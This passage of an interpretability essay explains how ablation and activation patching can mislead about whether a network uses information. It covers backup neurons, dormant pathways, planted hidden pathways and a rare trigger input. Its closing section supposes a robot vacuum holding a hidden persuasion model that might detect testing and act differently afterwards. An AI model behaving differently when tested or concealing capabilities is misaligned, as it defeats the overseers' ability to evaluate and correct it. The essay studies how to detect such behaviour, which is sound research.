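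Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups stay inactive until the main component is removed. They gradually weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most when four models judged statements true or false. The contributions of most of the later units they examined changed in proportion. One neuron in Google's Gemma 2 opposed the correct verdict with a strength of 2.1 in the unaltered model. As the main signal weakened and then reversed, the neuron began to support the verdict, eventually with a strength of 3.9. On this account, the neuron was responding to the main signal all along, and the ablation only removed its opposition to the verdict. The main experiments cover a single task, but seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying task followed the same pattern.

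This dispute matters less for deciding whether the removed information was used. In both accounts, changing the main component alters what later components do, so its content has effects inside the network even when the answer stays almost the same. A researcher who looks only at the answer can miss these effects.

### What removal leaves behind or breaks

Removing a state's content is difficult. Elazar and colleagues' method, for instance, may leave information that a later, nonlinear layer can still use.

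Setting an activation to zero creates a different problem, because zero may mean something to the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Zero is much further from 6 than 4 is, so later layers may treat it as a very strong sign of falsehood. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, a value *v* has the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two normal values and Δ is the value for the opposite kind of statement minus the value for the present one. The unaltered value always has a dose of 1, and the opposite value has a dose of −1. For a true statement, *m* = 5 and Δ = 4 − 6 = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 5 / −2 = −5. This reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Setting the neuron to 5 would give a dose of 0 and remove the distinction between true and false.

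Ablation can also disturb parts of the network unrelated to the removed information. Language models divide their final activations by a measure of their overall size, so an ablation that reduces this size amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and examined the 2% of words where it had mattered most. The divisor shrank for 90.66% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, for 98.75% when they used its average output, and for all of them when they used zero.

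As a rough indication, they estimated that this rescaling might account for about 30% of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% to it in the true-or-false task. Their main intervention replaced a neuron's value with its value from a matching statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the total the way removal does.

Hu and colleagues use birdsong as an example of how a sudden intervention can mislead. When researchers suddenly silence a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing gets worse at once. If they permanently destroy the region, the singing also gets worse at first, but then recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so singing depends on that region less than the immediate decline suggests.

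### Waking a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies in a state from another run, so it avoids arbitrary values such as zero. But researchers often copy only part of a state, and the network may never produce the resulting mixture in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can make unused information appear to control the answer.

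Suppose a layer has two activations, and later layers read only the second. On prompt A the activations are (4, 0), and on prompt B they are (0, 0). An outsider could use the first activation to tell which prompt the network received, even though it has no effect on the answer. The second could affect the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts, so copying both activations from A into the run on B leaves the answer to B unchanged.

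Now suppose a researcher copies only what lies along the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The patched state is

**h**_B + (**v**·**h**_A − **v**·**h**_B) **v** = (0, 0) + (4/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2).

The second activation is now 2, a value it had in neither run. The answer changes because the patch took a difference from an activation that later layers don't use and wrote it into one that they do use. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses the information along **v** to tell the prompts apart.

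Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small's name-copying task. They trained a direction in one layer so that patching along it would change the answer. Doing so reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave a reduction of −8%. The layer as a whole had hardly contributed to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also discusses these figures.

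Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, pointing out that the diagonal patch can also be described as separating two influences that normally cancel out. In the invented example, copying what lies along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, would change the second activation by −2, which offsets the +2. Makelov and colleagues agree that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they think it implausible that a network really represents the same thing twice, with opposite effects, in nearly every layer where such a direction can be found.

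Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the effects added up exactly in Makelov and colleagues' example, the rest of the layer would have contributed about −55%. On unaltered inputs the network always receives both parts together, so the effect of the whole is a better guide to whether the layer matters.

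Later work also suggests that the way researchers search for directions exaggerates the effects of those directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz had a small model judge film reviews, and found a direction in its last state that shifted the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They had found it with the usual training, which rewards ever larger shifts. When they instead trained directions to match the shift from replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared.

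Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the problem by planting hidden pathways in language models, and so knew which patches depended on them. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful learned patches worked mainly through hidden pathways. Liu's detection test worked well when a planted pathway produced unusual activity in individual units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that activating a hidden pathway can be harmless, so unusual activity alone does not invalidate an experiment.

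### Inputs that nobody tested

Liu built the pathways to be inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so removing one would not change the model's answers to those prompts. The experiments with patches show that a pathway can change the answer once something activates it, so someone who ran only the benchmark might wrongly call it useless.

Natural components can be just as selective. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads, which seem idle in the name-copying task when the main heads are intact, sometimes copy names on more varied text. In another experiment, they listed for each word the ten neurons that compensated most for the loss of a head. The neuron that appeared most often was in the top ten for only 16% of the words.

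Testing random inputs can put an upper limit on how often a state matters, but cannot show that it never does. If changing a state has no effect on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it matters on fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A system that handles a million inputs a day might still use the state on 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive. The test would probably miss a rare password that makes the system behave differently.

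### Three claims of non-use

When people say that a network does not use some information, they may be making any of three claims, and these need different evidence.

| Claim about the state | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It had no effect on these inputs | Changes to its content on each input, both alone and together with possible copies and backups | A change that affects an output or later state that counts |
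| It has no effect on any input | A proof from the network's structure, or a test of every possible input | One input on which changing the content matters |
| It would have no effect after further training or with new tools | Stated limits on the training and tools, and a proof that nothing within them could use the state | A retrained network or added tool that makes use of the content |

A researcher can sometimes prove the claim about every input. One kind of layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations, then combines them into 768 numbers for the rest of the network. If *W* is the grid of weights that does this and **v** is a direction with *W***v** = 0, then for any amount *c*

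*W*(**h** + *c***v**) = *W***h**.

The rest of the network receives the same numbers however large *c* is. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions have this property, so at least three-quarters of the available directions can hold information that the rest of the network cannot access. Testing a sample of inputs could not establish this as firmly.

The proof holds only while the weights stay the same. Further training could change *W*, and an engineer could attach a new output that reads **v** directly. A probe is itself a new tool, so decoding information with a probe refutes the claim that no tool could use it. That claim can be true only of an unreadable record.

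The claim is easier to test if it is limited to particular training and tools. For example, a researcher could train two copies of a network on a new task for a day. In one copy, she would shuffle the state's contents among the inputs so that the contents no longer matched the inputs. If the other copy learned faster, the stored content must have helped. Similarly, in the delivery robot example, both robots received the same update, but only one benefited from accurate corridor lengths. If both copies of the network learned equally fast, she could conclude only that this amount of training on this task had not made the content useful.

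### Testing one candidate state

Hu and colleagues recommend separating information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses, by changing or removing the information and checking whether later states or behavior change as expected. Because a change alone does not show what the component does, they also recommend stating its supposed function in advance and predicting what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. They add that the result depends partly on the method of measurement, and that researchers may need to revise their initial choice of neurons, features or circuits to study.

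This is good advice for showing that a network uses information. Someone who expects *no* change also has to show that the test could have detected one. Suppose a probe finds that one layer of the robot vacuum's network predicts whether a person is about to leave the room. A researcher who wants to know whether the vacuum uses this prediction could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which effects count, such as the vacuum's route or its later internal states, and how small a change would matter.
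2. Check the weights to see whether anything later can read the state. If nothing can, the state has no effect on any input, and only the question about further training and new tools (step 7) remains.
3. Copy in the state from a run in which the person stayed, using both the whole state and the part the probe reads. Do the same with a state that is known to steer the vacuum, to confirm that the test works.
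4. If the route does not change, look for changes in later layers. Repeat the swap while holding later components at their original values, and again while also changing any suspected copies.
5. If the route does change, compare the effect of the part with that of the whole state, and look for unusual activity that might indicate a dormant pathway.
6. Search for inputs on which the swap matters, including rare ones, instead of relying on a random sample.
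7. Train the network further, or attach a new output, and compare the results with those for shuffled content.

If the route changes only when later components are held fixed, that is evidence that something was compensating. But holding them fixed can produce combinations that never occur in the intact network, so the researcher should confirm the result by another method, such as removing the suspected backups.

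### Whether to worry about the vacuum's video

Suppose the researcher finds that the vacuum contains a detailed model of human psychology, and that the model has never affected what the vacuum does. Flint would still want the owner to know, so that people can decide whether to deploy the vacuum, or can shut it down while it is still accumulating knowledge. It may be too late for either once the model has a visible effect.

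Flint worries less about stored video than about such a model, because he is looking for information that is ready for action. One of his readers suggested that information is ready for action when it is stored in a simple enough form. Flint replied that simplicity cannot be the only factor. Marks carved into wood every night to record the moon's position are very simple, but they are much less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even one stored in a complicated computer file.

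However, the vacuum may be able to turn the video into a model. Suppose it has 1,000 hours of footage and can analyze two hours of it in an hour. Building the model would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. With a processor a hundred times faster, it would take five hours, so the vacuum could build a working model overnight. An owner who checked only for finished models would have very little warning.

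This is a good reason not to treat the video as harmless, but it does not make the video and the model equally worrying. The footage can become a model only if the vacuum has a suitable learning program, enough computing power and something to start the program. A cheap vacuum with a recorder may have none of these. If it has them, the program may be more worrying than the footage, because it could learn about people from other data too.

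A finished model also shows that the vacuum, or whatever trained it, was able to build one. The owner should still check that the probe has found more than a few leftover correlations, because the networks that Ravichander and colleagues studied retained information their task did not need. But if the model correctly predicts how persuasion will affect people the vacuum has never met, leftover correlations probably don't explain what the probe found.

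The owner also has different options for each. She can delete the video and check that the files are gone, or remove the learning program and keep the video. If the psychology model is spread through the same network that steers the vacuum, she may not be able to remove it without breaking the steering, and she could not easily confirm that no copy remained. Switching the vacuum off is then the safer choice, especially if it might be able to detect testing, because its behavior during the tests would then be poor evidence of its behavior afterwards.
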